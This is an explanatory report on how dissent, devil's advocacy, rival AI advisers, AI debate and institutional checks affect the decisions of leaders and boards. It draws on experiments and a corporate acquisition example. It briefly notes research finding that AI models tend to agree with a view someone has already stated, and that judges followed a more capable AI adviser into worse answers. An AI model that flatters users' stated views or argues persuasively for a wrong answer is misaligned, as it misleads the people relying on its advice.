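Disagreement helped even when everyone's first choice was wrong. In that case, groups that disagreed still failed about three-quarters of the time, and their advantage over unanimous groups was only just statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences and chose without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

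Directors who have all read the same AI paper may start out like the unanimous groups. One of them may know the largest customer's head of purchasing, but if everyone already wants to buy the motor maker, she has little reason to mention it. A devil's advocate who doesn't know about this contact can't bring it up.

### Dissent for show

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* describes how a leader who has already made a decision might include a "domesticated dissenter" in meetings to create the appearance of debate. The same leader may shut out people whose objections are harder to manage. When Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed escalating the war in Vietnam in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson excluded him from discussions of the policy.

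Johnson kept listening to George Ball, the under secretary of state, who also opposed escalation and argued against it at length. Ball wrote in his memoirs that Johnson announced he would call him the "devil's advocate", to give outsiders an explanation if they heard about Ball's objections. Ball meant what he said, but the label made it easy for people to treat his arguments as a performance. In Nemeth's second experiment, the same label removed the benefit of dissent even when everyone knew the advocate was sincere.

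Staged dissent may be worse than none, because the record will make it look as if the leader considered the objections. A board can look for it by asking which decisions changed in the past year because someone objected. If the same director has argued against 12 proposals and none of them changed, the proposals may all have been good, but more likely nobody took the objections seriously. The board can also check when the objections were made, because a critic who first sees a proposal after the chief executive has announced it to staff can embarrass her but probably can't change her mind.

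### Agency heads who listened, then decided

*Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) found that the leaders it covered heard disagreement more often than the groupthink literature can suggest. The researchers interviewed 20 heads of American federal agencies and similar bodies, none in foreign policy, for more than three hours each on average. Experts on government had nominated ten as outstanding, and the researchers chose the other ten at random. The study examined whether the outstanding executives were more "vigilant", Janis's word for leaders who seek out diverse views, examine the risks of their favourite option and are willing to change their minds.

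Both groups described fairly vigilant habits. On average they drew on more than five kinds of sources, and their own subordinates made up only 27% of the sources they mentioned. All 20 named at least one way they encouraged disagreement. Some consulted the junior staff who would have to carry out the policy, some withheld their own view until others had spoken, and one occasionally held a secret ballot. One executive left a meeting pleased that nobody had opposed an idea, until a colleague explained that around there, "if people disagree with you, they don't say anything".

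The outstanding executives differed from the others more in their decisiveness. Seven of them mentioned its importance without being asked directly, compared with one of the others. One had seen too many organisations where putting off decisions did more harm than even a bad decision would. Another passed on Colin Powell's advice to start forming a decision with 30% of the information and make it with 70%. Kelman and colleagues suggest that in government, endless analysis may be at least as great a danger as groupthink.

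These are leaders' descriptions of themselves, and few would admit to ignoring dissent. Their staff might have described them differently. Nominators may also be more likely to notice decisive executives, whether or not their decisions are better. The researchers noticed the pattern during the interviews and had not set out to test it. When they later asked everyone to rate their own preference for decisiveness on a ten-point scale, the averages were 6.8 and 5.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group of 20.

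*I Won't Back Down*, a companion paper by Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, found that most executives, including all ten outstanding ones, chose as their hardest decision one that mainly took courage. They often knew what they thought was right and had to accept the political or organisational consequences. More criticism is unlikely to help with such a decision and may give the leader excuses to avoid it. A chief executive who knows she should close a failing division may learn little from another round of devil's advocacy. But leaders who are wrong can feel just as certain, so she should be able to name the objections she has heard and say why they didn't persuade her.

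### When assigned dissent has helped

The simplest way to reconcile Nemeth's experiments with the earlier ones is that an assigned critic can be less useful than a sincere one but still better than none, since most of the earlier experiments compared devil's advocacy with an unopposed proposal or a search for consensus. The formal method also requires a team to answer the criticism and revise its plan, while Nemeth's participants read the objections and then listed their own thoughts or solutions. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from having to respond in an orderly way, whoever makes the objection.

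Assigned dissent can also help a group use information that its members hold separately. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the method only for teams that are used to constructive criticism, and they warn that it may help less when the best option is harder to detect.

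Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, ran an experiment on people's tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Over a series of decisions, this tendency fell in groups that had real differences of opinion and also used a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate may make it easier for people with private doubts to speak, because they no longer have to be the first to object.

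A group that hears more objections still has to make sense of them. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, found that disagreement led student groups to consider more perspectives, but that pausing to restate the discussion step by step was what helped them combine those perspectives. The result is tentative because the study had only 12 groups in each condition, but a chair can easily try this.

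Before the meeting on the acquisition, the chair could ask each director to write down privately whether to buy the motor maker and what worries them most. If a director opposes the purchase, the chair should give her time to make her case and avoid calling her the devil's advocate. If nobody does, the chair can assign a critic on the first of the four days, before the chief executive has committed herself, and give the critic the contracts and emails as well as the paper. The team behind the proposal would then have to answer each objection in writing with a change to the plan, new evidence or a reason for rejecting the objection. The critic should spend at least part of the time calling customers. If a customer says it is testing another supplier's motors, the directors can check this for themselves, even if they think the critic is only playing a part.

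## AI systems as critics and rival advisers

A human critic of the motor maker deal has four days and may have to annoy the chief executive. An AI system could list objections in minutes, and it has no career to protect. If an AI adviser's polished paper leaves the directors with little to say, other AI systems might supply the disagreement. The board could have an AI argue against whatever view the directors are settling on, or against the adviser's recommendation. It could also put the same question to several AI advisers and compare their answers.

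### Criticising the group or its adviser

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants made a prediction alone, saw one from a simple AI model, discussed the case and then voted. In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined as a devil's advocate. The experiment compared versions that argued against the group's initial majority with versions that argued against the AI model's prediction. Some versions posted three short criticisms at the start, while others replied throughout the discussion.

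Only the version that kept arguing against the AI model's prediction made groups significantly more accurate, and that result barely reached statistical significance. With four versions under test, one such result could be due to chance. The improvement also came mainly on cases like those in the AI model's training data. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few previous offences out of that data, and in the experiment the model was right about only 37.5% of them, compared with 62.5% of the others. The critic didn't reliably help with those defendants, perhaps because it had no information about the gap. A board that wants an AI to attack its adviser's recommendations should therefore give the critic a record of the adviser's past mistakes.

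Groups with this critic had longer discussions and made the most accurate decisions, but they rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a critic did. A chief executive who chose a critic based on how well directors thought their meetings had gone might drop the one that helped most.

When the AI critic attacked the majority's view, accuracy did not change significantly. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. The critic also sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it. It ran on GPT-3.5, and the far stronger models of 2026 would probably argue better.

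A critic that objects to everything can also discourage people from taking good advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. For some, an AI recommended a category. For others, it showed evidence for and against each category, or argued against whichever one the person had chosen. People working alone were right about 80% of the time, and the AI was right either 90% or 65% of the time.

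With the 90% AI, people answered most accurately when they saw a plain recommendation. With the 65% AI, they did best with balanced evidence, although its lead was statistically significant only over the critic. Compared with people who saw recommendations, those who faced the critic followed the 65% AI into fewer mistakes but missed more of the 90% AI's correct answers. The critic objected to people's choices even when the AI agreed with them, so an objection did not show what the AI had concluded.

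These figures are rough, because the better AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items and the critic argued only by highlighting words. But the pattern fits the arithmetic of overrides. A chief executive with a very accurate adviser should therefore probably save the critic for irreversible decisions and subjects where the adviser has a poor record.

### When a junior disagrees with three seniors

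An AI critic might be more valuable if someone in the group already has an objection but is afraid to raise it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied this with 96 people in 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bolder one. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to agree with them, although everyone received the same pay in the end.

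Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell which objections came from the junior.

| Juniors' average scores | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments plus private channel |
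|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

With counterarguments alone, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but their sense of safety hardly changed. Some described a more fluid atmosphere, and one no longer felt like the only person who stood out. With the private channel, juniors felt much less safe. They typed more but didn't send more messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

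The interviews suggest why the private channel backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nobody had a reason to feel hurt when the seniors ignored the AI's own objections, but a junior who had sent an objection through it had to watch the group dismiss it and could not defend it openly. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and by then the discussion might have moved on.

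Lee's team had proposed the private channel in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a design paper without an experiment, because they had expected anonymity to make people feel safer. In an experiment with 48 people, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they had already found that AI counterarguments made both juniors and seniors more satisfied. But the juniors' safety scores with the AI have exactly the same average and spread in that paper as in the 2026 one, so the later study probably includes the same groups. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence.

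Groups still followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Neither option was objectively right, so the study can't show whether the AI improved any decisions. It also had only 12 juniors for each version of the AI, and they were strangers playing a role. Lee and colleagues accept that a private channel may still be worth having where open dissent brings severe punishment. If an analyst merely feels awkward about questioning the motor maker's valuation, the finance director would probably do better to ask for the analyst's doubts in person.

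### Helping a group share what it knows

An AI can also help a group find the right answer without knowing it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw the same four, and each member also saw two that nobody else had, so the group had to combine what its members knew to identify the best candidate.

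In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without seeing the ratings. After each new message, it scored from 0 to 100 how much it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest score was above 70, it took that step. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI and 32.6% of those without. The success rate was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

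Playing devil's advocate was one of the AI's three tasks, and the experiment didn't test it separately. A group counted as correct only if all its members chose the best candidate. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may have come from persuading the last holdout rather than from finding the best candidate. In the experiment, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, whereas directors who have all read the same AI paper may start out in agreement.

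Even so, this is encouraging evidence for an AI that manages the discussion and leaves the decision to people. At the board meeting, such an AI might notice that one director has said nothing and ask what she knows. If she knows the largest customer's head of purchasing, her answer could help the board more than a list of the AI's own objections.

### How much three advisers are worth

The board could also ask several AI advisers and follow the majority. Suppose each of three advisers is right 80% of the time about whether to buy a company. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the advisers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the board gains no accuracy by paying for more than one.

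Agreement among advisers is also weaker evidence when they share errors. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 98.5% of the time when all three agree. If their errors coincide, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. A board that sees three matching recommendations can't tell from the recommendations alone whether the advisers' errors are independent.

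Measurements suggest that AI models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second such model may be less likely to catch the mistakes the first still makes.

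Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is:

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The majority answer was right 72% of the time, while nine independent voters with the same strengths would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model did as well as the majority on these questions and better on two other sets. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

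The "correct" answers in that study were the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But the same pattern appears with questions that have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

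On some questions, every model gives a wrong answer, so no way of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no such questions in certain multiple-choice tests but did find them among open-ended questions in mathematics and programming. A company's question about which firm to buy is probably more like the open-ended kind, because it doesn't come with a list of possible answers.

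Adding more advisers doesn't remove the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models advisers whose errors are all influenced by a common factor. If each adviser is right 80% of the time and this factor gives their underlying scores a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of advisers would be right only about 88% of the time, which is worse than three independent advisers would do.

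*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) found even less independence in a test with real investment advice. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily recommendations on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. When each model said either buy or sell, all three said buy about 96–97% of the time, even after the market had fallen. By a formula like Kohli's, the three together were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

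That result probably overstates how much the models agree. Zhang left out "hold" recommendations, so a day when Claude recommended buying and DeepSeek recommended holding did not count as a disagreement. The test also covers only one market, mostly technology stocks, over less than a year. But shared optimism among three vendors' models is a serious problem for a board considering an acquisition, because three recommendations to buy may reflect little else.

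### Choosing a rival from another company

Buying the second adviser from a different company seems the obvious remedy, and Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company share more errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit can be small. If two advisers each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of false claims that both accept is:

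shared errors = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two advisers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces these shared errors to 8.2%. Lowering each adviser's error rate to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 6.8%. A company that chose a less accurate rival just because it came from another vendor could therefore end up with more shared errors.

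Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models that anyone can download and run. They used simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

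Giving two AI advisers different evidence may make them more independent than choosing them from different vendors. If both read only the documents that the motor maker's owner supplied, both will miss whatever the owner left out. One of them could instead work from customers' accounts, court records and interviews with former employees. It shouldn't see the other adviser's paper first, because AI models tend to agree with a view that someone has already stated. None of these studies tested advisers with separate evidence, so it's uncertain how much this would help.

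### Using disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement between two advisers is just as informative when they tend to make the same errors, although their agreement is less reassuring. Suppose a leader's main adviser and a second adviser are each right on about 90% of yes-or-no questions. When they disagree, exactly one is wrong, and because they are equally accurate, it is equally likely to be either. The chance that the main adviser is wrong therefore rises from 10% to 50%, however strongly their errors are correlated.

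Advisers whose errors are correlated disagree less often, so the rival exposes fewer of the main adviser's errors. Suppose each adviser is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18 questions, and the rival exposes nine of the main adviser's ten errors. With a correlation of 0.4, they disagree on about 11, and the rival exposes between five and six. A weaker rival can also help. If it is right only 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a disagreement raises the chance that the main adviser is wrong from 10% to about 21%.

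A rival adviser is more useful for showing people where to look than for adding a vote. A finance director who checks every valuation will find an error in one out of ten. If he checks only those on which two equally good advisers disagree, he will find an error in one out of two, which gives him a much better reason to stay alert. He should still check a few of the valuations on which they agree, because both advisers will be wrong on some of them.

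Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The company asks each model separately whether a claim and its opposite are true, for example that the largest customer will renew its contract by June and that it won't. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error that a simple comparison of their answers would miss. When the researchers applied the test to models' written answers and adjusted for a tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't catch an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

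### Letting the advisers debate

A leader who sees two advisers disagree still has to decide which one is right. In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and attack each other's case while a person judges. Researchers hope that people can spot a false claim more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed.

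Debate worked better than consulting one AI in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a consultation.

Comparing a single adviser with a debate can make the adviser look worse than it would be in practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that the original version of consultancy assigned the adviser the wrong answer to argue for in half of the cases. It also describes results from Khan and colleagues, who found that judges agreed more often with a more capable adviser and so became less accurate. This result is a good warning about a persuasive adviser with an agenda. But a chief executive's adviser may choose the right side 90% of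 the time, and then hearing a debate could lead her to reject good advice. Some researchers have tested an "open" consultancy in which the AI chooses its own side, which is closer to how a company would use it.

The benefit of a debate also depends on who judges it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports tests in which single AI judges were no more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Debate pushed them further towards their initial beliefs. Judges that started with a correct belief gained 2 to 8 percentage points in accuracy, while those that started with a mistaken one lost 5 to 9. A chief executive who has a cheap model read the debate and report the winner could therefore lose the benefit. She would do better to read a short debate herself and check the one or two facts on which the advisers disagree.

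### Whether machine dissent counts as authentic

In Nemeth's experiments, people responded better to a critic they thought was sincere than to an assigned critic who used the same words. An AI instructed to object is an assigned critic, and everyone in the group knows it. Chiang and colleagues had hoped that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without risking anyone's standing in the group. The model did spare people that risk, but it didn't persuade the majority. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, some seniors noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, which made it less credible, as it would a human dissenter.

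A rival adviser that disagrees without being told to is closer to an authentic dissenter. Its answer depended on the evidence and it could have agreed, so its disagreement is evidence, as a sincere director's is. A board can use this evidence without settling the philosophical question of whether an AI believes anything. It can record how often its main adviser turned out to be wrong when the rival disagreed.

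Unlike a sincere colleague, an AI won't raise its objection again at the next meeting unless asked, and directors can easily ignore it, as the seniors did. Lee and colleagues suggest asking every member of a group to reply briefly to the AI's objection before the vote, but they haven't tested this.

A director can also oppose the purchase in her own name if she checks a rival adviser's warning about the motor maker and comes to share it. Her colleagues will then be dealing with someone who believes the objection.

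## Boards, staffs and rules that give a veto force

A director who opposes the motor maker deal in her own name still needs time on the agenda, and colleagues who haven't already promised the chief executive their votes. Most of the remedies so far also depend on the leader wanting them. A chief executive can write down her own valuation before she opens the AI's paper, but she may drop the habit when she gets busy, and her successor may not adopt it. Staff procedures, board structures and laws can outlast one leader's habits, although leaders often have the power to weaken them.

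### A neutral manager for the debate

A president's advisers disagree even when no one asks them to, and the most influential aren't always the best informed. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed turning these conflicts into a structured debate in front of the president, a system he called multiple advocacy.

According to the summary of George's article (American Political Science Association, 1972), the system requires the leader to make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering, and to make up for large differences in the advocates' resources. The leader must also find faults in the process and correct them before they affect the decision. George identified nine kinds of fault by studying American decisions about whether to intervene abroad or escalate a conflict.

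The resources George had in mind included access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) describes the requirement as similar intellectual and bureaucratic resources for each side. AI can upset that balance. If the team behind the acquisition can answer any objection overnight with ten pages of analysis, a doubtful director with one free evening is at a serious disadvantage, even if she is right. The company could give her the same AI system, an analyst for two days and access to the owner's documents.

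George wanted the president's national security adviser to manage the debate as its "custodian", and not also to advise on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's political power or carry out decisions. An adviser who has praised a policy on television has a reason to keep bad news about it from the president. In the acquisition, the company secretary or an independent director could manage the debate, but the finance director shouldn't if he helped to build the case for buying.

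A formal process can also raise a question that nobody wants to raise personally. According to George's notes, the United States kept biological weapons although only the army really wanted them. Neither the defence secretary nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of recommending a change, so the issue never reached the president. Under Richard Nixon, a system of formal study requests helped bring the issue to him, and he renounced the weapons.

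### Why leaders let the balance go

In the 1988 thesis *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested George's ideas on four issues from the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, when the advisory process came close to George's design. The process didn't produce a range of options when Carter's advisers broadly agreed. Moens concluded that the custodian could help in such cases by joining the argument, which George had advised against. The system broke down when the custodian stopped protecting the free flow of information and open participation.

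Moens recommended that presidents insist on a reasonable range of opinions when they appoint advisers. A neutral chair can't create that range at the meeting if every director has formed a view from the same AI paper.

In *Comment*, a reply to George, Destler (1972) objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. The custodian probably needs the president's confidence to have any power over other officials, so insisting on a debate the president doesn't want is risky. Destler also quotes Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. The president will therefore be slow to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake. An executive who commissioned a paper from an AI adviser also has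 pride to protect, even though the AI has none.

Leaders also tend to narrow the debate over time. Pfiffner cites William Newmann's argument that most presidents start with a fairly formal process and end up relying on a few trusted advisers. Kowert argues that some presidents work best with conflicting opinions and others with more consensus. If he is right, an advisory process that suits one leader may fail under the next.

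A leader can quickly undo even a long-standing system of this kind by dismissing the people who run it. In an article for Lawfare, a former official of the US National Security Council describes how the second Trump administration, on its third day, removed the council's career staff on loan from other agencies, then fired more people in April and May 2025. According to AFSA, the association of American diplomats, this left a "skeletal" council headed by the secretary of state. The secretary held the custodian's job while also advising on policy, defending it in public and carrying it out, the combination George had warned against. The former official was among those removed, and the diplomats have an interest in a strong role for career staff.

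### When agencies can check each other

Tyler Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War* is the largest test of whether such arrangements matter, covering 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 (reviewed in Mastro 2025, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*). Jost classifies a government's national security institutions by whether officials can easily get information to the leader, and whether agencies can see and challenge each other's information.

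| Type of institution | Can officials easily inform the leader? | Can agencies check each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | Yes |
| Siloed | Yes | No |
| Fragmented | No | Little or not at all |

Jost found that states with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than other states to start international crises in which they failed to achieve their main goals. In Mastro's reading, the design of these institutions was a better predictor of how states decided in crises than whether they were democracies or dictatorships. Integrated institutions also give officials a reason to look for information, because officials know the leader will hear it and rivals will look for mistakes in it.

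China under Mao Zedong allows a comparison of two ways of using advisers under the same leader. In 1962, when Mao still let his officials deliberate, China avoided serious miscalculation in a crisis over the Taiwan Strait. By 1969 he distrusted them and had shut them out. He expected that ambushing Soviet troops on the border would lead Moscow to ease tensions, while Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif heard from the military before he approved an incursion into Indian-held territory at Kargil, but he lacked a system in which other agencies could challenge its advice.

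A company can unintentionally create silos with AI. Suppose the chief executive receives one AI report on the motor maker's finances, another on its contracts and a third on its engineering, and nobody else sees all three. The financial forecast may depend on steady sales of a motor that is obsolete according to the engineering report. She would have to spot the contradiction herself. If each department could read and comment on the others' reports, somebody else might spot it.

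Even leaders who are able to set up integrated institutions often reject them because well-informed officials are politically dangerous. Such officials can oppose the leader in public, turn other politicians against him or, in some countries, remove him by force. Jost argues that leaders who fear their officials accept worse information in return for safety. Those who worry mainly about domestic politics tend to choose fragmented institutions, while those who face serious foreign threats tend to choose siloed ones. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 have changed from one type to another, usually years after taking office.

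Leaders who feel secure are more likely to choose integrated institutions and may also be under less pressure to start a reckless crisis, which could explain part of the pattern. Mastro objects that Jost sometimes treats officials' information as clearer than it was. Officials may lack the important facts too, and a leader who receives good information can still dismiss whatever doesn't fit his beliefs. Mastro also says it's unclear which kind of bureaucracy can gather information fastest in a crisis, or how much information a leader needs.

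AI could make the trade-off Jost describes more tempting. An AI adviser can't stage a coup or criticise the leader on television, so a leader who fears competent officials could shut them out and still get competent analysis. But he would lose the officials' sources and the people who could tell others that he had ignored a warning.

### A chief executive who can ask an AI instead of the board

In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive who can't assess a deal herself can ask the board for advice or quietly ask an AI instead. The board gives better advice, but a tough board will replace her for needing help, while a friendly one will keep her. Shareholders decide in advance how likely the board is to be tough.

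Suppose a correctly assessed deal is worth €100 million, the board gets the assessment right 60% of the time, and the chief executive's bonus for a success is €2.5 million. Keeping her job is worth another €3 million to her. If the board has a 50% chance of being tough, asking for help is worth €3 million to her on average, half from the bonus and half from the chance of keeping her job. If she keeps quiet, she gets no bonus but is certain to keep the job, which is also worth €3 million, so she is just willing to ask.

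Now suppose she has an AI that solves 20% of the problems she can't solve herself. Keeping quiet becomes worth €3.5 million, because she may get the bonus as well as keep the job. She will stop going to the board unless shareholders make it friendlier. The toughest board that she will still consult is given by:

chance of a tough board = (board's success rate − AI's success rate) × bonus ÷ value of her job

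The bonus also falls, because a safer job gives her more reason to look for deals and shareholders can motivate her with less money. But a smaller bonus makes the board's help less valuable to her, so the board has to become even friendlier. The table continues the example, assuming that the effort of finding a deal costs her the equivalent of €1.25 million.

| AI's success rate on problems she can't solve | Bonus (€ million) | Chance of a tough board | Company's profit over two periods (€ million) |
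|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 2.50 | 50% | 158.4 |
| 20% | 2.08 | 28% | 158.0 |
| 40% | 1.79 | 12% | 157.7 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 0% | 157.5 |

The chief executive still consults the board in every case, because shareholders have made it friendly enough for her to do so. The AI's availability therefore weakens supervision even if she never uses it. A friendlier board keeps some chief executives it should replace. Chief executives don't gain overall, because lower pay cancels out the value of the safer job.

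In this example, the company loses less than 1% of its profit, and it can gain much more if AI also makes the chief executive better at her own work. If AI lets her assess two-thirds of deals correctly without help, instead of half, and also solves 20% of the rest, profit rises to about €172 million and the chance of a tough board falls to 23%. Shareholders would gladly accept that, so the model gives little reason to keep AI away from chief executives and more reason to watch what happens to the board.

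Giving directors their own AI only partly restores supervision. Suppose the chief executive's AI solves 20% of the problems she can't, and the directors' AI raises their success rate by the same 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%. The chance of a tough board is then 42%, up from 28% but still below the original 50%. Ferreira and Li find that supervision recovers only when AI improves the board's advice considerably more than it improves the chief executive's alternative.

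Using AI to monitor her makes no difference in the model, because shareholders have already given her enough reason to disclose her problems. It would help if the board could prove she had withheld something and her contract penalised it, but Ferreira and Li think strategic problems are too hard to specify in a contract. A company could instead record what she asks its AI system and let the board's secretary inspect that record. This would weaken her reason to prefer the AI, since the model assumes she can consult it in secret, but she could still use a private account.

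Generous severance pay would also make it safer for a chief executive to admit that she needs help. Ferreira and Li have to assume a cap on severance, because without one, shareholders could often have both a fully independent board and an honest chief executive. The cap is realistic, since American tax rules penalise payments above roughly three times base salary and investors' advisers object to generous severance.

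All these results come from a model without data. It treats the board as one person who could solve any problem given enough time, which overstates what real boards know. It also assumes that the board's advice is better than the AI's. If the AI's advice becomes better, the chief executive has no reason to ask the board for help. Testing the predictions would require finding chief executives who began using AI for reasons unrelated to their companies' performance, and checking whether their boards then became friendlier.

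### Investors who vote as their adviser recommends

Shareholders face a similar problem. A large fund may own shares in several thousand companies, each of which asks it to vote on directors, executive pay and sometimes mergers. Many funds buy recommendations from proxy advisers, and two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business.

Proxy advisers' recommendations strongly influence how shareholders vote. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Malenko and Shen compared companies just above and below a threshold ISS used to decide which pay plans to examine closely. They estimated that a negative recommendation reduced shareholders' support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points. In *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015), Iliev and Lowry found that more than a quarter of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS.

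Some funds let a voting service automatically vote their shares as recommended unless somebody intervenes. Critics call this "robovoting". If nobody looks at the recommendation before the vote, this is rubber-stamping in the strict sense. But a fund that owns 0.01% of a company gains almost nothing from studying its pay plan, so following a specialist can be the best use of the fund's money.

The harm comes when many funds make the same sensible choice to rely on an adviser. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) models shareholders who can buy an adviser's recommendation or do their own research. When the adviser's information is poor, too many shareholders rely on it instead of doing research, so the vote draws on less knowledge than it could.

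Some investors are now replacing these advisers with AI. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes and use an internal AI system to help analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings. This removes an outside firm's influence, and a fund can instruct its own AI to follow its own priorities, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the recommendations. If several large funds build their systems on the same AI model, they may also share its errors, as funds that followed the same proxy adviser did.

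### Reasons, records and dissent

Requiring leaders to explain their decisions can improve their judgment, depending on who will read the explanation and when the leaders learn they must give one. In a review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more critically when they know in advance that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards it. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend what they have done.

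The chief executive should therefore write her reasons before she knows what the chair thinks of the motor maker, and someone who hasn't taken a side should read them. This rule should apply whether she accepts the AI's advice or overrides it.

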